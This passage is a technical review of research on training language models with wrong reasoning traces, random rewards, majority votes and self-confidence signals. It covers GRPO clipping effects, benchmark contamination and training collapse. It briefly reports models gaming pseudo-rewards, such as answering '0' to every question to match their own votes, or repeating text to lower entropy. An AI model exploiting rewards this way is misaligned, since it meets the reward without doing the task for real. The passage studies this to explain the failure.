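This experiment is the best evidence that closeness is not a sufficient explanation. All five sets were about equally predictable to the student, but its accuracy fell by almost two-thirds. When trained only on deliberately flawed traces, it scored below the untrained model's 12%. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces gave 19%, so those traces must contain something useful that the deliberately flawed ones lack.

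The Countdown puzzles give a less artificial example. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, a solver can compute 86 − 50 + 63 − 42. In one wrong trace, the model computed 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. It followed the rules, using every number once, but chose the wrong operations. Solving these puzzles consists almost entirely of choosing the operations, so a model can learn little else from a trace that misses the target. Training on wrong traces gave less than half the accuracy of training on correct ones here, the largest gap on any of the four tasks.

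In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted human-written solutions instead. They sorted the mistakes of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, into six types, such as arithmetic slips, wrong operators and forgotten steps. A program then inserted these mistakes into solutions from GSM8K and, in most versions, carried the consequences through the later steps. They trained the model on 361 versions of the data, in which the share of corrupted solutions ranged from none to all.

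Accuracy (pass@2) fell from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. The untrained model scored 22% with just one attempt, so training on fully corrupted solutions made it worse.

That average does not isolate the effect of wrong steps, because it combines three kinds of solutions: those with wrong steps and a wrong answer, wrong steps and the right answer, and right steps and a wrong answer. The way the program made the errors may also exaggerate the harm. If every training solution omits its last step, a model can learn to do the same. A model's own mistakes vary from trace to trace, so there may be no single bad rule to learn.

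The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with correct reference answers, and accuracy recovered to about 60% at every level of corruption. They also tried fine-tuning on eight three-line examples, each with a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, this model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for one first fine-tuned on the clean solutions and 35.0% for one with no fine-tuning. So a few false sums can teach a useful format, but here the model learned to solve the problems from rewards based on correct answers.

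Puduppully and colleagues tested training on correct answers with useless steps. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems. In one version, they paired each problem with the steps from an unrelated problem, and in another, they shuffled the tokens in some of the sentences. The table gives the share of correct answers on problems of different lengths. The longest training problems had 15 operations.

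| Training steps | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

Valid steps mattered much more on long problems than on short ones. When trained on steps from other problems, the model still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, so it evidently learned to work out short answers without written steps. On the longest problems, it did hardly better than always answering zero, which is right about 15% of the time.

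Shuffling a tenth of the sentences did no measurable harm, although none of the model's own traces then passed the step checker. Presumably the intact sentences still contained enough of the method. The same may be true of natural traces with a few local mistakes, but these models were trained only on synthetic problems, and pretrained models may respond differently.

### What a final-answer label measures

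A final-answer label is a noisy measure of the steps, and how noisy it is depends on who wrote them. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each step has the same independent chance of being right, and any wrong step spoils the answer:

| Chance that a step is right | Solutions with a correct answer | Share of right steps in wrong-answer solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 3% | 69% |

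For the strong model, 88% of the steps in wrong-answer traces are correct, compared with 100% in right-answer traces, so removing the wrong answers improves the data only modestly. Removing them improves the weak model's data much more but leaves almost none of it. Real solutions also include right answers reached by luck, which make the correctness of the final answer a less informative label for both models.

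This is one reason to be careful about applying results from stronger teachers to self-training. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers often follow good reasoning, but a model that is failing at a task may produce little good reasoning. A teacher can also pass on skills that the student lacks. If the teacher was trained with correct answers, its methods can carry some of that information to the student, even when every final answer in the student's training set is wrong. Hou and colleagues' wrong solutions, for example, came from a model that had already been trained with rewards for correct answers.

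In Chandra and colleagues' experiments on MATH, which model wrote the traces mattered about as much as whether their answers were right. Gemma-2-2B scored 15% after training on its own traces with wrong answers, and 19% after training on either its own correct traces or a larger model's wrong ones.

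## Why can random or wrong rewards improve some models?

A training set of wrong answers can still contain good reasoning, so it is hard to tell what a model learned from it. Reinforcement learning allows a stricter test because researchers can assign rewards at random. Shao and colleagues gave each response that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote in training a 50% chance of being rewarded, regardless of whether it was correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by almost three-quarters as much as it did with rewards for correct answers.

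Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must come from what the model could already do, from some quirk of the training procedure, or from the test.

### Why a coin toss should have no effect

Shao and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Their model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and training raised or lowered the probability of every token in a response in proportion to that response's relative score, called its advantage.

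Suppose 12 of the 16 responses are correct. If a fair coin decides the rewards, about six of the correct responses are rewarded and six are penalised, so the pushes towards and away from correct answers cancel on average. The pushes on the four wrong responses cancel in the same way. Most of the rewarded responses are correct, but this doesn't help because most of the penalised ones are correct too. As with training on a model's own exact samples, the average update is zero, and a single run should drift in no consistent direction.

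When each response was rewarded at random with a fixed probability, accuracy fluctuated at first but eventually rose by roughly 15 to 20 points. This happened at all four probabilities tested: 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001.

### Rewards for wrong answers

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The table shows its gains from four of the rewards that Shao and colleagues tried.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
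|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| One particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| Winning a coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 points |

To make the wrong labels, they sampled 64 answers to each training question, took the most common one as the label, and kept only the questions where that label was wrong.

Training on wrong labels is milder than it sounds. To match the label, a response has to reach an answer and put it where the checker can find it, so rambling and unfinished responses earn nothing. The researchers suggest that wrong labels therefore act partly as a format reward, and that many of them are close enough to the truth that matching them takes mostly correct reasoning. Some supposedly wrong labels may also be right, as in the study by Zhu that Gupta and Joshi survey, where training entirely on such labels scored 9.0 points lower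 on MATH-500 than training on clean ones.

Rewarding every answer except the correct one is far more destructive. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this on arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance quickly collapsed.

The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo and Llama models improved very little with random or wrong-label rewards, and some got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from wrong labels, but less reliably from random rewards. In an experiment by Lv (also in Gupta and Joshi's survey), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. It learned nothing when 50% were flipped, a level at which the rewards carry no information on average.

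### How clipping could favour what the model already does

GRPO reuses its samples. In Shao and colleagues' setup, the model writes 1,024 responses and then gets eight updates, each on 128 of them. By the second update, it is no longer quite the model that wrote the responses. GRPO therefore tracks a ratio r for each token, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With advantage A, each token contributes

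min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

to the quantity that training maximises, where clip(r) holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a rewarded token passes 1.2 times its old probability, its contribution stops growing and the upward push ends. Once a penalised token falls below 0.8 times its old probability, the downward push ends. Clipping exists to keep updates small, but it also upsets the cancellation:

| Ratio r | Push after a win | Push after a loss | Average push |
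|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

If a token had a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, and its lower limit is 0.68. Clipping can therefore push the token up after random rewards have lowered its probability, but can never push it down after they have raised it. A token at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so random rewards only need to raise its probability slightly before clipping starts pushing it down. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping moves probability towards outputs the model was already likely to produce.

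The example treats each token separately, but the probabilities must sum to one. If only one other token has the remaining 0.15, its limits are 0.12 and 0.18. When the favourite rises above 0.88, the other token falls below 0.12, and clipping pushes that token up and the favourite down. So the example does not prove that favourites gain overall.

Experiments suggest that clipping sharpens the model's output distribution. During training with coin-toss rewards, the average probability of the tokens in the model's responses rose with clipping and stayed about level without it. The clipping account is therefore a version of the distribution-reshaping explanation.

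The evidence that clipping also causes the rise in accuracy is weaker. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none reliably improved accuracy. Two of them set up the batches so that each response was used for only one update. This cut the number of updates eightfold, so those runs also had less training. The third deleted the clip from the formula. Its results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy.

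Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares only sizes. When rewards are coin tosses, the unclipped signal points in random directions and averages out, while a small correction in a constant direction adds up. If the ratio were exactly 17 and the correction always pointed the same way, the two would be equal after averaging over about 17², or 290, responses, and a single training step uses more than a thousand.

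The improvement without clipping is a bigger problem for the clipping explanation. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping sharpens the model, because entropy fell with clipping and rose without it in their runs. But accuracy could rise either way, so the gain does not require sharpening. The two groups used different training software and different prompts, and this model is very sensitive to its prompt.

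### The habit of reasoning in code

Sharpening helps only if the model's existing tendencies are good. Shao and colleagues found one such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65% of its MATH-500 answers, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, because it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%.

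If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half the gain. That estimate could be too high, because the model might write code mostly on easier problems. To test the habit directly, the researchers made untrained models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual prompt | Forced to start with Python |
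|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training with random rewards. The same sentence lowered the other three models' scores. This is good evidence that training with random rewards brings out a habit the model already had, and it explains why models without a useful version of the habit gain nothing.

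Writing code cannot be the only habit involved. When Shao and colleagues required responses to contain no Python, the reward for format stopped working, but the reward for wrong labels worked as well as before on MATH-500. Avoiding repetition may be another useful habit, because a reward for any response that did not repeat the same string more than ten times also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

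Qwen2.5-7B's improvement is harder to explain by clipping. The model wrote code in 92.2% of its answers and was much less accurate with it (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Training with wrong labels reduced its use of code, and its accuracy rose. If clipping had amplified the model's dominant habit, it would have used more code and become less accurate. The wrong labels themselves probably pushed the model away from code, perhaps because answers without code were more likely to match them.

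True rewards, by contrast, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code at first, but this use later declined as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language.

### A low starting score

The 49.4% starting score depends on the prompt. Shao and colleagues used the one that Qwen's developers supply, and other ordinary prompts gave the untrained model between 55.8% and 63.2%. When they put a passage of "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, in front of each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%, only two points below its score after coin-toss training.

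Other meaningless passages did not always help, so finding this one was partly luck. Better formatting explains little of the accuracy gain. The share of answers the grader could read rose by only about five points, from 78.9% to 84.1%, while accuracy rose by 19.4 points.

The chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, has a similar effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen models scored much higher on MATH-500 without the template, before any reinforcement learning. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only raised its score to what it already was without the template.

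To this extent the gain is an artefact, because training changed the model's answers mainly by undoing the effect of a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers claiming better reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least show larger gains than adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues now write that such gains on Qwen models need not reflect improvements in capability, and they recommend testing any new training method against random rewards as a control.

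### Leaked test problems

The other possible artefact is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
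| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama, probably because Qwen had seen the problems in training. It could not complete any problems from the two newest benchmarks.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the model's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. Gains were smaller on AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release. On that test, rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 problems, so they treat differences below about two points as noise.

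*Reasoning or Memorization?* provides a cleaner test by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model. Random and wrong-label rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which were even smaller on the ten-step problems. The paper concludes that the gains on MATH-500 come mainly from contamination, meaning the presence of test problems in the original training data.

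The leak is well established, but this experiment doesn't prove that it caused the gains. The arithmetic answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, and the reward depends on how close the model gets. Writing code that the model cannot run is unlikely to help much with such calculations, so a model that had gained only that habit could improve on competition problems and still fail here. Shao and colleagues also note that the model stays accurate on familiar benchmark problems with changed numbers, so it cannot only be recalling stored answers.

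*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the stored answers inside the model. During training with rewards based on wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problems and solutions. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The correct answers to LiveMathBench problems remained hard for Qwen to predict.

The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, to see where the improved answers came from. Copying from layers up to 20 recovered much of the accuracy, but copying from layer 21 onward recovered far less. They think layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer, while later layers adapt to that signal. They could raise or lower the model's performance on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this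 region.

This is good evidence about which parts of the network matter, but weaker evidence that those parts retrieve memories. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a switch to code would produce such questions too. Llama is also a weak control because it had gained little accuracy to transfer. Even on LiveMathBench, the trained Qwen model improved slightly, and mostly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers attribute this to format and to abilities the model already had, so even in their view memory does not explain everything.

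Memory and clipping could also work together, because the tokens of a memorised answer tend to have high probabilities, and clipping would favour high-probability tokens most. On the ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, so clipping can limit both increases above 0.6 and decreases below 0.4.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues think the model's strength matters more than clipping or leaked problems. They applied coin-toss rewards to a Llama model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply as training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When they trained on harder problems from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved, while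 the Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ still did.

Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. Suppose n of 16 responses are correct. Before division by the standard deviation, an accurate checker would give the correct responses a combined advantage of

n × (16 − n) / 16

The formula gives 4 when eight responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Coin-toss rewards give correct responses zero on average, so the expected loss is the full amount, which is smaller for a strong model. This helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve, since removing the signal cannot make a model better. The formula also gives 1.75 when only two responses are correct, so a small loss alone does not distinguish strong models from weak ones.

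The Llama result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen. It is weaker evidence against contamination as the explanation, because both the original Llama model and the teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues note.

### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* avoids leaked problems by using newly generated school-style arithmetic, and it separates the effect of a model's strength from the effect of response quality. The researchers took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one after another 5 billion tokens of more selective data. They stored responses from each version, assigned them random rewards, and trained both versions on the same responses and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of model version and response source.

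| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of responses. Both versions had the same number of correct responses rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain this difference. Something in the later version's existing abilities made it easier to improve.

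One checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training with random tokens in place of questions. Its prompts still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. When the researchers removed the instruction and trained the same checkpoint on random tokens alone, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation. Neither setup included a problem to solve, so the model could not have learned from solving problems. The instruction could still prompt it to reason in steps and finish with an answer, and training could strengthen those habits.

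The researchers propose using random rewards to probe what a model can nearly do already. They prove that if the rewards and all training decisions ignore correctness, replacing the answer key with a different one would not change the distribution of training runs. Any improvement must then come from the model, its inputs and the training procedure. With this probe, they describe three stages in OLMo-2's development:

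| Training so far | Average gain from correct rewards | Average gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| 3,896 billion tokens | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| A further 5 billion selected tokens | Large | +26.8 points |

Results from the third stage vary widely between runs and checkpoints. The average gain of 26.8 points comes mostly from four of eight runs, which reached 59.0% to 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from this later training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Given this variation, seeing no change in one run of one checkpoint is weak evidence about whether a model can benefit.

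The highest scores, such as 68.5%, also need careful interpretation because choosing the best of 32 runs by test accuracy uses correct answers, even when the training rewards were random. The average gain doesn't depend on this selection, so it is the better measure of what random rewards can do.

It is unclear how much of that average comes from using existing knowledge in a new way and how much from simple reshaping. The researchers accept that training may only have made the model produce correct responses more consistently. They did not measure pass@k, which could help separate the two explanations. If the untrained checkpoint already solves most of the problems within a few dozen attempts, random rewards have mainly made its better attempts more frequent.

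## Can a model's confidence or self-agreement replace correct answers?

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but the probabilities a model assigns to its answers might. If they do, they can serve as implicit labels, and sharpening them will raise accuracy even though nobody checks the outputs.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Squaring these gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their total of 0.38 gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. If the first answer is right, accuracy on this question rises by 16 points. If the second is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 24%, and squaring and dividing by the total again lowers it to 11%.

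### What sharpening theory guarantees

Huang, Block and colleagues turned this idea into a theory in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, published in December 2024. For each prompt x, let y*(x) be the response that the original model finds most probable. They call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model would produce y*(x) at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. The definition does not require y*(x) to be correct, so a perfectly sharpened model can still be wrong on every prompt.

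They analyse two ways to get there. One is to sample N responses per prompt, keep the one that the original model finds most probable, and fine-tune on those. The other is reinforcement learning with log p(y | x) as the reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible result of the second method is proportional to

p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1 this is the squaring in the example, applied to whole responses.

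Both methods need the original model to produce its favourite response reasonably often. The coverage coefficient measures this:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y*(x) | x)

If every favourite has a probability of 10%, C is 10. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some families of models, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. The fine-tuning method comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C for some families.

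This condition is hard to meet for long answers. If the most probable response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.0035%, and C is about 28,500. A looser version of the theory also accepts responses that are almost as probable, which requires much less coverage.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can also miss the most probable response. Suppose a response can begin with A or B. Only one response begins with A, and it has a probability of 40%. Two begin with B, and each has a probability of 30%. Greedy decoding picks B, because 60% of the probability starts there, and so misses the most probable response. If both B responses reach the same final answer and the A response reaches a different one, the B answer would win a majority vote with 60%. The hidden labels given by a model's most probable responses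 can therefore disagree with those given by its majority votes.

The researchers sampled 50 responses per question from several models and chose the most probable one. This method beat ordinary sampling for every model and task. It beat greedy decoding on at least one task for every model, but not on every task. Correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. The method sometimes failed because the model was weak, or because shorter responses have higher probabilities and choosing them cut out useful reasoning.

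Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on its most probable responses raised accuracy by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy decoding of the original model. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because the researchers chose combinations of model and task where picking the most probable response had already worked well, and they reported the best checkpoint.

### Sharpening without training

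If the gains come from sharpening, sampling from a sharpened distribution should produce them without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, which differs from sharpening it over whole responses. In the example with A and B, squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives the A response 47% and each B response 26%. Sampling token by token at T = 0.5 gives the A response 31% and each B response 35%, so the model's original most likely response becomes less likely than either B response.

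Nobody can list every possible response and rescale its probability, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting. Their sampler writes a passage, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is, corrected for how likely the rewriting step was to produce it. It makes ten of these attempts for every 192 tokens of progress. On MATH-500, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

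They compared this "power sampling" with GRPO, trained with correct answers to MATH problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Original | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
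| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling gave the two Qwen models about 86% of the gain from training with correct answers, and a lower temperature alone gave more than half of it. This is strong evidence that much of what reinforcement learning adds to these models is sharpening. It also means that a paper can report a large gain simply by comparing a trained model with the original sampled at a temperature of 1.

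The Phi results are weaker evidence for power sampling than they seem. GRPO barely changed Phi's score on MATH-500 and made the model worse at programming, so power sampling's 60-point lead on HumanEval is a lead over a failed training run.

A bigger worry is that power sampling could be retrieving memorised answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word, and a memorised solution should have an unusually high probability. Karan and Du also chose the fourth power partly based on accuracy on MATH-500, though any power above two worked about as well.

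Power sampling kept more variety than GRPO. With many attempts per problem, GRPO's pass@k levelled off below the original model's, while power sampling's stayed above the original's until those two converged. Sharpening by this amount evidently doesn't have to remove the less likely solutions that pass@k depends on.

### Training on votes and confidence

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) used majority votes as pseudo-labels for reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, and the most common final answer became the label. Training then used 32 of those responses and rewarded the ones that matched the label. The researchers trained each model on the same benchmark questions they later tested it on, without the answers.

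| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 → 83.4 | 12.9 → 40.2 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 → 80.5 | 7.9 → 23.3 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6 → 63.7 | 4.6 → 10.0 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 82.3 → 89.3 | 26.9 → 46.7 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The large Qwen gains on MATH-500 have the same problems as those from random rewards, since the starting scores depend heavily on the prompt and the models had probably seen the test. The Llama result is more informative. Llama models gained very little from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, but one gained 15 points here, so its votes probably contained useful information.

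More surprisingly, the models became more accurate than their own original majority votes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, and afterwards its single answers were right 83.4% of the time. Sharpening the answers to each question towards their original majority could not produce this gain, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others. The models could still have learned something simple, such as a habit of finishing solutions and formatting the answer properly.

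Other methods reward confidence directly, without a vote. Entropy minimisation rewards responses during which the model's next-token distributions had low entropy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits a May 2025 paper by Agarwal and colleagues as the first to study this for language models after pretraining. SSD usually raises entropy among the plausible tokens, because it trains on samples drawn at a high temperature.

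Zhao, Kang and colleagues proposed a related reward called self-certainty in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), also from May. It is the average over tokens of

KL(U ‖ p) = −log V − (1/V) × Σ log p(v)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and U gives every token a probability of 1/V. The value is zero when the model has no preference and grows as the distribution becomes more peaked. For the earlier three-token distribution of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, it is 0.95. Sharpening that distribution with T = 0.5 raises it to 2.8. GRPO then uses these scores as its rewards.

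*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that entropy minimisation improved instruction-tuned models from several families on mathematics and science questions. Some of the largest gains were for Qwen's mathematics models, which initially scored at or near zero because they followed the instructions badly. Learning to follow a format would be enough to produce much of that improvement.

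*No Free Lunch* (June 2025) found that rewards based on the model's own signals helped base models early in training, sometimes as much as correct answers did, but did little for instruction-tuned models. This fits the idea that the early gains come partly from learning format, which instruction tuning already teaches. However, Zuo and colleagues reported gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so some instruction-tuned models do benefit.

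### How training entrenches errors

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that majority-vote training should keep helping as long as the vote is more accurate than a single sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two possible causes of a wrong vote. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the researchers may have drawn too few samples to identify it.

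Taking more samples makes a majority vote more accurate only if the model's most common answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote of five samples is wrong about 32% of the time and a vote of 65 samples about 5% of the time. If those percentages are swapped, the 65-sample vote is wrong about 95% of the time.

He and colleagues derived what happens next. Suppose the majority answer has probability p, and training maximises the reward for matching it with a KL penalty of strength β. The best result for that step moves p to

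p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. If the majority answer stays the same and the updates keep making progress towards this target, the model ends up giving that answer every time. A real update covers only part of the distance, so this takes longer than the formula suggests. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, and neither proof depends on whether the answer is right.

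He and colleagues looked for this pattern by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

They also trained the same model with majority votes on about 17,000 problems. At first it matched or outperformed a model trained with correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the share of responses agreeing with the vote kept rising. They tried many settings for five kinds of reward, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. Zuo was a lead author of both this study and *TTRL*, which had suggested that such training could support "unbounded lifelong learning".

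The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since entropy is low when a model repeats itself. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

Majority voting can also reward wrong answers that aren't caused by mathematical errors. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example in which the model's reasoning steps were correct but it put "0" in the answer box. A model that answers "0" to every question gets the full reward because its sampled answers always match.

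How soon this happens depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics after prolonged training with either majority votes or self-certainty, although Zuo and colleagues had reported large gains for the same model. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with majority votes stayed stable. With self-certainty, it collapsed after about 200 steps.

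He and colleagues suggest using the time a model takes to collapse as a measure of how well its preferences match correctness. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with correct answers. The paper presents this measure as needing no reference answers. But it defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would give, so measuring it as defined requires reference answers.

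In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per problem and compared how often each answer appeared with whether it was right. Very common answers were mostly right and rare ones were mostly wrong, but frequency didn't reliably predict whether the answers in between were right.

GRPO makes this worse by giving the largest advantages to the responses that match the weakest majorities. If a fraction m of the responses match the vote, each of them gets an advantage of

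√((1 − m) / m)

This is 3 when 10% match and 0.33 when 90% match. Putting this much weight on a rare success makes sense when the labels are correct, but when they come from votes, a small majority mostly means the model doesn't know the answer.

In a preliminary test, Yu and colleagues replaced these advantages with fixed values. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Their full method also drops answers of middling frequency and ends by fine-tuning the model on responses that match its new majority votes. It raised this model's average on three tests from 45.9% to 52.9%. Most of that gain came from the fine-tuning, which is more sharpening. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the gain came from dropping the answers of middling frequency.

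### Why wrong pseudo-labels can cancel out

A model that becomes entrenched in a wrong answer to one problem does not always get worse at others. When He et al. trained a model on only 32 or 128 problems, it did not collapse. They then chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority votes were wrong. After 100 training steps, every pseudo-label was wrong, yet the model's scores had improved on two other mathematics tests.

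They attribute the stability to the model changing very little when it trains on so few problems. That explains why training stayed stable, but not why the model improved. In a related experiment, after training on single problems with mostly wrong rewards, the model solved two other problems it had previously gotten wrong. It had also solved those two after training on them directly, so they were probably problems where almost any sharpening would help.

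A model can also learn the right class when most of its training labels are wrong, if the errors are spread across the other classes. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) studied image classifiers whose training labels had been deliberately scrambled to protect privacy. At the strongest privacy setting the paper used for the CIFAR-10 images, a simple way of scrambling labels among ten classes would keep the right label 23% of the time and assign each wrong one 8.5% of the time. The right label is still more common than any other, so a model trained on many similar images can learn it.

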